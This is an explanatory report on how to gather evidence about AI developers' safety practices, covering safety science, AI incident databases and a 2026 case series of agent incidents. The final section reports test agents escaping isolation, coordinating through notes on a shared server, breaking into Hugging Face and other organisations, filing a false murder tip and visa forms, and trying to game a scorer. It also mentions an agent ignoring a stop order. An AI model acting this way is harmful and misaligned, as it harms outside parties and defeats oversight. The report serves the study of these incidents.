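# Building an Empirical Evidence Base on the Safety Practices of AI Developers

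## Why safety science has little evidence about what works, and why AI developers pose the same problem

An AI developer's safety practices are what it does to reduce the harm its systems might cause. It may test a model before release, monitor the AI agents working on its computers, or restrict those agents' internet access. Laws require some of these practices, and frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability available, adopt others voluntarily.

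A regulator deciding what to require, or a board deciding what to pay for, has to ask whether a given practice reduces serious accidents, and how anyone would know. Other industries have faced these questions for decades. Safety science, the academic study of accidents and their prevention in factories, aircraft, hospitals and power plants, has produced a very large literature but surprisingly few answers to them.

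Suppose a developer cuts its coding agents off from the internet and wants to know whether this made them safer. It would start by counting incidents. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system causes harm or crosses a boundary set for it, such as an agent deleting a customer's database. A *near miss* is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not, such as an agent issuing the delete command but lacking permission to run it. A *precursor* is a measurable event or condition that lies on a path to a catastrophe and occurs more often than the catastrophe. For example, agents finding working passwords in the files they read would be a precursor of a large break-in.

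Incident counts are of little use without the *exposure*, the amount of activity in which an incident could have occurred. If the developer had four incidents in 10,000 agent runs (a run is one attempt by an agent at one task) before the change and six in 60,000 runs after it, the count rose but the rate fell from four per 10,000 runs to one. The fall may still be due to a *confounder*, a factor that affects both which practices a developer adopts and how many incidents it has. For example, a new security team might cut the internet access and, in the same month, fix the permissions that let agents do most of the damage. *Selection bias* is the error that arises when recorded incidents differ systematically from those that occurred. A developer that learns of incidents only through customers' complaints will hear about deleted databases but not about a database that an agent copied without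 the customer noticing.

### Many theories, few tests

In *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, Rae, Provan and colleagues (2020) argued that researchers in their own field have "stopped competing empirically". The journal *Safety Science* alone had published more than a thousand articles in five years, but Rae and colleagues judged the effect of all this work on theory and practice to be marginal. Systematic reviews repeatedly found many publications about each theory but only a few weak studies of whether interventions based on it work. Industry had adopted the theories before anyone tested them.

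Their standard comes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who judged whole sequences of theories rather than single papers. A research programme makes progress if each new theory predicts something its predecessors did not and at least some of those predictions turn out to be true. It degenerates when its supporters spend their effort explaining away failed predictions.

Three popular ideas fail this test, according to the manifesto. The oldest is safety climate, employees' shared perception of how much priority their organisation gives safety. Dov Zohar introduced it in 1980, with new predictions about what causes and prevents accidents. Forty years later, Rae and colleagues could point to many questionnaires for measuring safety climate and many commercial programmes for improving it, but not to successive theories whose new predictions had been confirmed by data. Only after almost three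 decades did a few safety researchers seriously challenge the questionnaires.

STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Nancy Leveson published in 2004, applies general systems theory to the causes of accidents. Researchers have since used it to analyse many past accidents, but the theory has hardly changed. A rival, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, also draws on general systems theory. Nobody has yet found a case in which the two make different, testable predictions, so there is no empirical basis for choosing between them.

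Safety cases are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. Companies were already using them widely by 1996, when the journal *Safety Science* first mentioned them. Regulators in aviation, rail, shipping, oil and gas, and nuclear power now treat them, or something like them, as the main confirmation that a technology is safe. Researchers contributed a notation for drawing the arguments and rules for reviewing them. Yet in 2016, a cross-industry review co-written by some of these researchers still listed the effectiveness of safety cases as a subject that needed research. Safety cases may well prevent accidents, but the studies that could show whether they do are missing.

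The manifesto is an opinion piece, and its three examples were chosen as representative rather than by sampling the field, but later evidence supports its main point. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025), for which RAND Europe examined 53 reviews of workplace safety research, describes one review of 90 evaluations of safety training, three of which measured accident or injury rates. Another review covered 16 evaluations in the dairy industry, none of which measured changes in injuries or deaths. Evaluators far more often measured what workers knew about safety or how they rated the safety climate.

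Newer safety theories, like older ones, have been adopted before they were tested. One of them, Safety-II, studies why work usually goes right rather than why it sometimes goes wrong. In *The Emperor has no clothes*, Cooper (2020) objected that regulators in Australia, Britain, the Netherlands and New Zealand had taken up Safety-II and related ideas without any peer-reviewed evidence that they reduce injuries. Cooper is not a neutral judge, since he works for a private firm and defends the traditional approach. But *Debates and politics in safety science* (Haavik, 2021), which takes no side, also describes debates among the main schools that persist "despite a lack of progress". Some regulators have also made a good safety culture a condition of a licence to operate, as Sherratt, Szabo and Hallowell point out, even though researchers still dispute the concept.

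Rae and colleagues propose that researchers mostly study ordinary work instead of accidents. Accidents are rare and complicated, investigators have already filtered the facts by the time a researcher sees them, and each accident has too many possible explanations to refute a theory. Hopkins (2014) adds in *Issues in safety science* that an analysis of what caused one accident does not by itself show what would prevent the next, which takes further argument or evidence. Ordinary work happens every day, and anyone with access can watch it. A researcher can, for instance, measure both a leadership practice and what workers know, and see whether the practice changes that knowledge. Researchers who follow this advice learn how a practice operates, but they probably cannot test directly whether it makes accidents less likely, which was the regulator's question. Rae and colleagues accept this limitation.

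### Where the evidence is better

There is some empirical basis for preferring certain ways of managing safety over others, although the manifesto claims there is none. Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022), in *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, found 100 studies good enough to analyse, 16 of them randomised trials, and ranked the approaches fairly clearly. Engineering controls, such as machine guards or the removal of a hazardous material, prevented more injuries than other approaches, especially when they worked without any worker having to decide to use them. Safety training on its own did little. Efforts to improve safety climate had modest effects over short follow-up periods.

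Inspections appear to work too. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) pooled the available studies and found that inspected workplaces had a quarter fewer injuries than uninspected ones (relative risk 0.75, 95% confidence interval 0.57 to 0.97). The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, since Dyreborg and colleagues had found that enforcement of safety law over three years or more reduced the odds of an accident by only about 5%. Inspectors also tend to visit dangerous workplaces first, so inspected and uninspected workplaces are not fully comparable.

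There is some evidence that even safety climate predicts accidents. *Systematic Review of Workplace Interventions to Support Young Workers' Safety* cites a study in which workers who reported more safety climate problems had higher odds of reporting an accident two years later. This finding does not show whether improving the climate would have prevented any of those accidents.

In *The future of safety science*, Swuste, Groeneweg and colleagues see "tremendous improvement" over some 150 years, both in the understanding of accidents and in the reduction of harm. In Germany, fatal work accidents fell from 2,696 in 1970 to 351 in 2023. It is unclear how much of such a decline is due to safety practices because, as Schubert and colleagues note, machines took over dangerous tasks and employment moved to less hazardous industries in the same decades.

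The good evidence is mostly about injuries that happen often. The European Union records about 3.2 million non-fatal work accidents a year that keep someone off work for at least four days, compared with roughly 3,700 deaths. Researchers can compare rates when accidents are this common. But Dyreborg and colleagues rated the evidence on administrative controls and on "soft regulation", such as audits and certification, as limited or insufficient. Much of what a regulator might ask of an AI developer falls into these two categories.

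### Why good evidence is rare

The first obstacle is that serious accidents can be too rare to show reliably whether a practice prevents them. Suppose an accident strikes each plant once in a hundred years on average, and a practice halves that risk. If 50 plants adopt the practice and 50 others do not, we would expect two or three accidents in the first group and five in the second over ten years. But if accidents strike independently, there is nearly a one in four chance that the plants with the practice will have at least as many accidents as the others. A very effective practice can therefore easily look useless after ten years, and few funders wait that long.

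Companies also rarely change one thing at a time. After a bad year, a factory may install guards, retrain its staff and replace the manager. If injuries then fall, no one can tell which measure was responsible. Dyreborg and colleagues found moderate to strong effects for such combined programmes, particularly those that included engineering controls, but this does not show how much individual components, such as coaching or posters, contributed.

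Firms also control access to their records, so researchers can study only the organisations that let them in. Schubert and colleagues planned to review inspections by both governments and accident insurers, but the insurers provided no reports, citing data protection, so the review covers only government inspections. Some firms could not supply usable data even if they wanted to, because they never recorded injuries in a way that allows comparison over time.

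Researchers who cannot observe accidents measure proxies instead, such as test scores, attitudes and reported behaviour. A proxy is acceptable once someone has shown that it moves with the outcome it stands in for, but Lloyd's Register Foundation found that most of this literature uses proxies without that evidence. A proxy that improves while the danger stays the same may do harm. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) argues that safety activities can reassure people when nothing warrants it.

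### What changes with AI developers

Anyone who studies AI developers faces all of these obstacles. The worst outcomes are rare. A developer that becomes worried is likely to tighten testing, monitoring and access within the same few weeks. The company owns the logs. The usual proxy, a model's score on a safety test, has no established relation to the harm the model later causes.

Safety practices are in some respects harder to study at AI developers than in other industries. A study of factories can include thousands of them, but only a few companies train frontier models, too few for most statistical comparisons. These companies keep their methods secret from competitors and try to keep their failures from the public. They also replace their models within months, so a three-year follow-up, the period over which safety enforcement showed an effect in workplace studies, would span several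 generations of models. No AI accident on the scale of Bhopal or Chernobyl is on record, so researchers have no cases of the outcome that matters most.

AI developers do have two advantages over traditional workplaces in studying safety. First, a company can log every command a software agent issues, whereas nobody has a record of every movement on a building site. Anyone with access to the logs can easily count exposure and can look for near misses. Second, many tests are easy to repeat. A developer can give the same model the same task a thousand times with a network block in place and a thousand times without it, assigning the runs at random, which no one could do with a chemical plant. Such an experiment largely removes chance and confounding, which are major problems in workplace research, but its results apply to real use only as far as the test resembles it.

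Experiments of this sort suit some practices much better than others. A network block, like a machine guard, works whether or not anyone decides to use it, and testing can show how often it fails. A rule that senior staff must review the test results before a release is harder to test, because no one can repeat the review a thousand times. It resembles the management practices for which more than a century of industrial experience has produced so little evidence.

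### Evidence about a model and evidence about a practice

Developers publish a good deal about how their models behave, which readers can easily mistake for evidence about how well the companies manage risk. Evidence about a model describes what it does under stated conditions, for example that it tried to get around a network block 12 times in 1,000 test runs. Evidence about a practice describes what difference the developer's own actions make, such as whether the block held in those 12 runs, whether the monitoring system raised an alert, whether anyone read it, and whether the developer delayed the release until someone had fixed the problem.

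A model's test scores do not reliably show how careful its developer is. A careless developer may release a well-behaved model by luck, and a careful one may report more bad behaviour than its rivals because it looked harder. Ranking developers by their models' test scores therefore repeats the error of the safety training evaluations that measured what workers knew but did not count injuries.

The randomised experiment with the network block falls somewhere between. It yields good evidence about the safeguard as built and under test conditions. But the practice also includes the people around the safeguard, who may switch it off to meet a deadline, grant exceptions to a favoured team, or stop reading alerts after many false alarms. Finding out what they do requires watching them at work, as the manifesto recommends, and frontier developers rarely give outsiders that access.

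## What public AI incident databases can and cannot show about developers

Several organisations collect press reports of AI failures in public databases, so outsiders can learn about some of a developer's failures without observing its work. Journalists and researchers also count the entries. Booth (2026), for example, wrote in *TIME* that reports of AI incidents had risen 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024. Such counts depend on how often AI systems fail, how much people use them, and how many failures become public. Developers have considerable control over what becomes public, so the counts are a poor basis for comparing their safety practices.

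### How the databases collect their entries

In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls starting the AI Incident Database (AIID) in 2018 because companies kept repeating one another's mistakes, whereas airlines had learned to pool their accident records. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, so the database includes near misses as well as harms. The editors record public allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

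*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AIID. The database's numbering had reached Incident 1618 by the end of July, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that four named individuals had submitted about half of all incidents in the database by May 2024.

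The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) belongs to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and runs almost without human editors. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process. A news platform groups articles by event. Language models sort each event into one of three classes: incidents, where an AI system led to harm; hazards, where it plausibly could have; and unrelated news. The models then classify the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label. Another model compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already in AIM and merges it with any it classifies as the same.

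AIM is much larger than the AIID, partly because it records some events more than once. It collects articles on an event for only four days, and a later article is likely to create a second entry. Mengesha and colleagues point out that follow-up stories often appear months or years after the event. They counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM, and the OECD website later listed a combined total of about 18,935.

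A third database, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), also reviews submissions from the public, but accepts controversies as well as incidents. One entry concerns Adobe training an image generator on a competitor's images. Agarwal and Nene counted 905 entries in AIAAIC in May 2024, when the AIID had 657. The two databases shared only six data fields, which makes them hard to combine.

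The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the AIID's reports by cause, type of risk and severity. It adds no incidents of its own, so a trend that appears in both has been observed only once. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test of the method on ten incidents. Two expert reviewers often disagreed about how severe the harms were, with an agreement score of 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After the researchers revised their instructions, the best model agreed with the reviewers' joint verdict at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. This result may not hold for other incidents, because the researchers used the same ten to revise the instructions.

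### From an event to an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a public database as a funnel with six stages. An incident, such as a coding agent copying a customer's files to an outside server, can drop out before it reaches the database.

1. **Detection:** someone has to be able to notice that the files have gone.
2. **Attribution:** they have to recognise that the agent copied them, and not an employee using the same account.
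3. **Recording:** someone has to write this down, and the record has to survive.
4. **Disclosure:** the record has to reach a person who reports it.
5. **Capture:** a contributor or an automated search has to find the report.
6. **Scope:** the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident, which may differ from the definition in any law.

Since an event must pass every stage, the probabilities multiply:

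recorded count = exposure × true incident rate × p(detection) × p(attribution) × p(recording) × p(disclosure) × p(capture) × p(scope)

Each p is the share of events that pass a stage, out of those that reach it. The formula gives the expected number of genuine entries, and the database's total also includes duplicates and false allegations. If 90% of events pass each stage, 53% end up in the database, but if 70% pass each stage, only 12% do.

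The chance that a database includes an incident varies greatly with the kind of harm. Mengesha and colleagues expect a database to include an American chatbot's shocking answer that goes viral, or a fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates. They expect it to miss a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a country where few people speak English. No single victim can afford to sue, and the lender may replace the model before anyone identifies the pattern.

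When an agent misbehaves on its developer's own computers, the first three stages take place inside the company, and the fourth usually depends on whether the company decides to publish. The developer's logging, monitoring and disclosure policies therefore largely determine how many of these incidents the public can count. The following invented figures for two developers illustrate this, assuming that every disclosed incident reaches the database.

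| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| True incidents | 20 | 50 |
| Share of incidents the developer detects | 90% | 30% |
| Share of detected incidents it discloses | 80% | 30% |
| Expected entries in the database | 14.4 | 4.5 |

Developer B has two and a half times as many incidents as developer A but only about a third as many database entries, because an incident has a 72% chance of becoming public at A and a 9% chance at B. Comparing their entries would therefore make B look about three times safer than A.

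Suppose B installs monitoring as good as A's and now detects 90% of its incidents, while still disclosing 30% of those it detects. Its expected entries rise from 4.5 to 13.5, although its agents behave as before. A researcher who used the database to evaluate the new monitoring would wrongly conclude that it had tripled the number of incidents. This is selection bias, because the practice being studied also affects how many incidents are recorded.

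### What the press picks up and leaves out

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports that the AIID contained in March 2025. They do not regard the collection as representative, because journalists favour surprising or controversial stories and contributors submit only a very small fraction of published articles. Almost all the submissions are in English. The number of articles attached to an incident is also a poor measure of public interest. One prolific contributor said they stopped looking for articles when new ones added nothing or when they ran out of time.

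Contributors' interests also affect which incidents are recorded. Of the 148 incidents that the AIID added between May and July 2026, about 15 concern Kosovo. Atherton, who edits the database, had noticed some manipulated election videos there and worked backwards through the local press. At least six others in the same batch involve Waymo's self-driving taxis. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a country or at a company.

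The databases contain very little about what happens after an incident, which matters more for research on safety practices. Since 2023, the AIID's editors have tagged reports in which a developer or deployer officially acknowledges an incident. Richards and colleagues found that 97% of the 163 tagged reports, which covered 48 incidents, did not meet the database's own definition of a response. Many described how victims, parents or legislators had reacted, and others contained only a company's remark to a journalist.

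Only five reports were official responses that the company had volunteered. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. According to Richards and colleagues, the companies promised to learn and improve but did not explain what they had learned or would do differently. A reader of the database can therefore find out that a safeguard failed without learning what it was, why it failed or whether the company replaced it.

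An investigation can reveal much more about an incident. After the first pedestrian death in a collision with an autonomous vehicle, regulatory bodies published detailed reports, and a later study, which Richards and colleagues cite, identified 24 separate sources of risk from the public reporting. Most incidents in the AIID have had no such investigation. McGregor had hoped that companies would contribute their own records, but eight years later few had, which he attributes largely to their fear of lawsuits.

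### The missing denominator

Even a complete list of incidents could not yield an incident rate without a denominator, a measure of how much the AI was used. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, argues that this denominator is missing for nearly every use of AI. Self-driving cars are the exception, since American regulators can obtain data on both crashes and miles driven.

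The right denominator for an incident rate is often unclear. In a hospital, it could be the number of AI model outputs, the number of AI recommendations that clinicians act on, or the number of patient visits in which AI played some part. As Santoro points out, each choice yields a different rate for the same harms. Likewise, if developer A's coding agents work for five minutes per run and developer B's work for two days, B may well have more incidents per run than A but fewer per hour.

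The OECD publishes AI incidents as a share of all news events about AI, and this share has fallen. But the denominator measures how much journalists write about AI, which does not necessarily match changes in how much people use it.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations involved a chatbot encouraging, or failing to discourage, suicide or self-harm by an American user who had raised the subject. They took OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and applied that rate to estimates of all chatbot use in the United States. This gave about 4 million conversations in which users raised the subject in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then used OpenAI's published test results to estimate how many of the responses were harmful. The estimated number of harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but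 their share of all conversations on the subject fell from 60% to 33%.

The incident databases contributed almost nothing to these estimates. The AIID had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated improvement comes entirely from OpenAI's tests of its models on difficult conversations, and Mengesha and colleagues applied those results to every chatbot on the market. When they allowed for uncertainty in the inputs, their simulation gave a 59% probability that use was rising while harm per conversation fell, and a 32% probability that no classification was possible.

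*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on how insurers could cover AI agents, is a broader attempt. It combines several measures of incidents into one index and several measures of use into another, with each set to 1 in 2023. By 2025, the incident index had grown almost fourfold and the use index about 19-fold, so the ratio of incidents to use had fallen by about 80%.

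Trout and colleagues list serious biases in their incident index:

- **AIID entries:** public attention to AI raises the number of reports, while familiarity makes individual failures less newsworthy. They suspect that the second effect, growing under-reporting, is much the stronger.
- **Company disclosures:** OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures such as banned accounts and removed content. A company that invests more in detection finds more violations, its criteria may change, and its figures include harms it prevented as well as harms that occurred. Some notices are probably duplicates, and there are gaps in the early data.
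- **Lawsuits:** filings depend on the legal market as well as on harm, and an allegation in court is not a proven injury. The data also come mostly from the United States.

Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio after leaving out each data series, and then each pair of series, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. The finding therefore does not depend on any one series, but this test cannot detect a bias that most of them share. For example, if the public learns of a shrinking fraction of failures, the ratio will fall even if AI systems are no safer. The decline was much smaller in the one comparison that takes both figures from the same company. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and its daily messages 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only an eighth. Trout and colleagues suspect that better detection hides some of the improvement. They describe their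 overall result as directional. It cannot rank developers because it covers the whole industry.

Exposure data would not fix the comparison between A and B either. Both made a million runs, so dividing reported incidents by runs still makes B look three times safer. The comparison also requires the probability that an incident at each developer becomes public.

### Correcting for unreported incidents

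Epidemiologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many cases are missing from two incomplete lists, based on the overlap between them. If the first list has n₁ cases, the second has n₂ and m cases appear on both, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ ÷ m. Suppose one database has 60 incidents, another has 50, and 15 are in both. The second database then contains a quarter of the incidents in the first. If it also contains a quarter of the incidents missing from the first, its 50 incidents are a quarter of the total, which is about 200.

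The calculation assumes that being on one list does not make a case more likely to be on the other. AI incident databases almost certainly violate this assumption. Mengesha and colleagues think that the AIID and AIM draw on substantially overlapping sources. In Agarwal and Nene's data, AIAAIC is one of the AIID's main contributors, with 25 incidents. Shared sources increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. If 30 incidents were in both databases instead of 15, the estimated total would drop to 100. Poor matching makes the estimate too high, because an analyst who fails to recognise the same event in two databases will undercount the overlap.

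News-based databases cannot include incidents that a developer keeps secret. Capture-recapture, which uses the overlap between two databases to estimate how many incidents both missed, might therefore estimate the number of missing public incidents but not the number a developer concealed, even if the databases were perfectly independent. A developer's monitoring alerts and its customers' complaints would be a better pair of lists to compare because they miss incidents for different reasons, but outsiders would need the developer's cooperation to see either.

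An auditor with access to a developer's logs could look for unreported incidents by drawing agent runs at random and checking them, whether or not the developer had noticed any incidents. Agarwal and Nene recommend regular audits of the incident databases to find misclassified entries, but those audits cannot find incidents that nobody reported.

The sample would have to be large. At B's rate of 50 incidents per million runs, a random sample of 10,000 runs would contain no incidents about 61% of the time. A sample of 100,000 runs from each developer would contain on average five incidents at B and two at A, and A's sample would still have about a one in six chance of containing at least as many as B's. Measuring detection directly, by planting simulated incidents and counting how many the company finds, may take less work. If B finds 30 of 100 planted incidents, the 15 real incidents in its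 internal records suggest a true total of about 50. This estimate works only if the planted incidents are as hard to find as the real ones.

Without access, researchers can at least calculate bounds. Mengesha and colleagues treat the number of recorded incidents as a minimum, which is reasonable once someone has removed duplicates and vague entries. Removing vague entries matters because two of the AIID's 12 matching entries for 2025, which described general patterns rather than particular events, accounted for nearly all of the estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harmful conversations.

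An upper bound requires an assumption about reporting. If we know only that between 5% and 100% of incidents become public, A's 14.4 entries could represent anywhere from 14 to 288 incidents and B's 4.5 anywhere from 5 to 90, so we cannot tell which developer is safer. But suppose an audit shows that 60% to 90% of A's incidents become public and only 5% to 15% of B's. Then A had between 16 and 24 incidents and B between 30 and 90, so we can conclude that B is more dangerous. Rough evidence about how well a developer detects and discloses its incidents could therefore be more useful than a larger database.

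Comparing one year with another cancels out a bias only if the bias stays the same, and the biases in these databases change. This weakens Mengesha and colleagues' reason for preferring trends to absolute numbers. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes a drop in the AIID's intake in 2022 to limited data collection, not to fewer incidents, so any growth measured from that year is partly a recovery in data collection. The bias for a single developer also changes whenever that developer improves its monitoring or decides to publish more.

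### What the databases do support

One well-documented case is enough to show that a type of failure can occur, even if the database is missing many others. For example, in AIID Incident 1542, an agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of an alignment director at Meta after she had told it to stop. If the reports are accurate, developers cannot dismiss this kind of failure as hypothetical. Readers need to check the reports themselves, because the database's editors have not ruled on their accuracy.

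Entries about different companies can also show that a problem affects more than one product. Between May and July 2026, the AIID added court cases involving false quotations or citations that people attributed to ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Westlaw's CoCounsel. These entries do not show which product invents sources most often, but they give every developer of a legal assistant a reason to test for the problem and real examples to build the test from.

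Incident dates can also show that a developer had public warning of a problem. If a failure was in the news a year before a developer released a product with the same weakness, a regulator can ask what the developer did in response. If the developer never tested for a widely reported failure, that is evidence about its safety practices. A developer with no entries cannot be assumed to have good practices, because it may have had incidents that it did not notice or disclose.

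## How the AI agent incidents of 2026 came to light and what was learned from them

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers and submitted false or unwanted forms to government websites. Some incidents had gone unnoticed at the developer for months. The disclosures form what medical researchers call a case series, a set of described cases with no comparison group. They can show how failures happen and how people discover them, but not how common they are.

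The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and from what Anthropic, the Philadelphia police and the US State Department have said about incidents involving Anthropic's Claude models.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed, and when | When the developer told those affected | Who published it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
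| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI, 19–20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July |
| Claude models break into three organisations | From April 2026 | Anthropic, from 23 July | By September | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Claude model breaks into a fourth organisation | January 2026 | Anthropic, August | By September | Anthropic, September |
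| Claude model submits 20 visa applications | August (19 forms, year unclear) and May 2026 (one form) | Anthropic, late September | 8 October | Anthropic, 9 October, without naming the agency |
| Claude model submits a false murder tip | 18 July 2026 | Anthropic, 28 September | 7 October | Philadelphia police and Anthropic, 9 October |

### From break-in to disclosure

The Hugging Face incident began with ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and relied on isolation to keep the agents off the internet. Some of the agents got online anyway, broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, and downloaded four private code repositories.

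Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure. While investigating the alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys that the agents had collected. Simon Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. In terms of the funnel that Mengesha and colleagues describe, Hugging Face had detected the incident, but nobody had attributed it to OpenAI's agents until the two companies compared their records.

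OpenAI could have intervened earlier, but the warning signs it recorded did not reach the people who could have acted on them. In May, its agents began leaving one another notes on a shared internal server. Late that month, an internal team saw this and also saw agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, an alert led staff to a test run in which agents were leaving notes on the server, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, another alert revealed that agents had taken control of the server. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the notes or understand their significance.

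Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes how OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. It checked more than 141,000 runs and found that three models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Two of the organisations had not noticed, according to the headline of Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026).

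The first search missed a batch of transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* explains that Anthropic found them in August while compiling material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They included the oldest break-in Anthropic knows of, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried out in January. Anthropic found it only because it had invited outsiders to investigate the other break-ins.

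Anthropic then extended its search to tests in which it had deliberately given Claude internet access, and on 9 October it published the less serious cases it found there. In *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, Ghaffary reports that these included exploiting basic software flaws, submitting forms and getting around restrictions on public data. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website, claiming to recall seeing someone who matched a description. A spam filter stopped the tip before any investigator saw it.

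In the Philadelphia case, the police account in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* implies that Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to tell the police, 81 in all. The police objected to a "two-month delay in detecting and reporting", which combines the two periods. A rule requiring developers to report promptly after discovery could have shortened only the last nine days. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI took eight days from the first intrusion to the alert and one more to inform Hugging Face, so such a rule could have shortened only the last day.

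The delay for the visa forms is less certain. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) dates the forms to August and May without giving a year, while PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) places the August forms, 19 of the 20, in 2025. If they date from August 2025, more than 13 months passed before the State Department heard about them. If they date from August 2026, the delay was between five and ten weeks. In either case, Anthropic took more than four months to report the form from May. The department had processed none of the 20 forms.

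Two further cases involve OpenAI. In September the company apologised after one of its agents hacked an Australian health data portal, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). The other case came to light through an outside research laboratory, Transluce, which recorded a failed attack on the US Education Department's website by agents that apparently belonged to OpenAI, as The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports. Outsiders can evidently detect some incidents without access to a developer's logs, although they may struggle to prove whose agents were responsible.

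### Who investigated the Hugging Face breach, and what they found

The Hugging Face breach is by far the best documented of these incidents. In July, Hugging Face published a forensic report based on what the agents had done to its systems. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, published a joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

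OpenAI had the most access, since it controlled the logs, the models and the damaged systems, but it was also investigating itself. It hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings. Hugging Face's records provided a further check because they contained the address of OpenAI's server and an account the agents had used to store files at another company. The attribution to OpenAI's agents therefore does not depend only on OpenAI's own statements.

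Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded the incidents in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's response and its planned remedies. Almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, but Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They also admit that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting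 and redaction decisions, although they stand by their findings.

The two August reports give largely the same sequence of events. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. Both reports draw on OpenAI's logs, so their agreement is weaker corroboration than agreement between independent sources would be. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

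According to OpenAI's report, the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and reached a more specific conclusion: the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, so many agents had an impossible task and looked for a way to cheat. They had already worked out how to produce the required answers, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained improperly. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

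If the agents were after the answers, OpenAI could reduce the temptation by keeping the answers off public websites. If impossible tasks led the agents to attack the scoring system, removing those tasks would probably help more. Neither remedy makes it safe to rely on a weak barrier between the agents and the internet.

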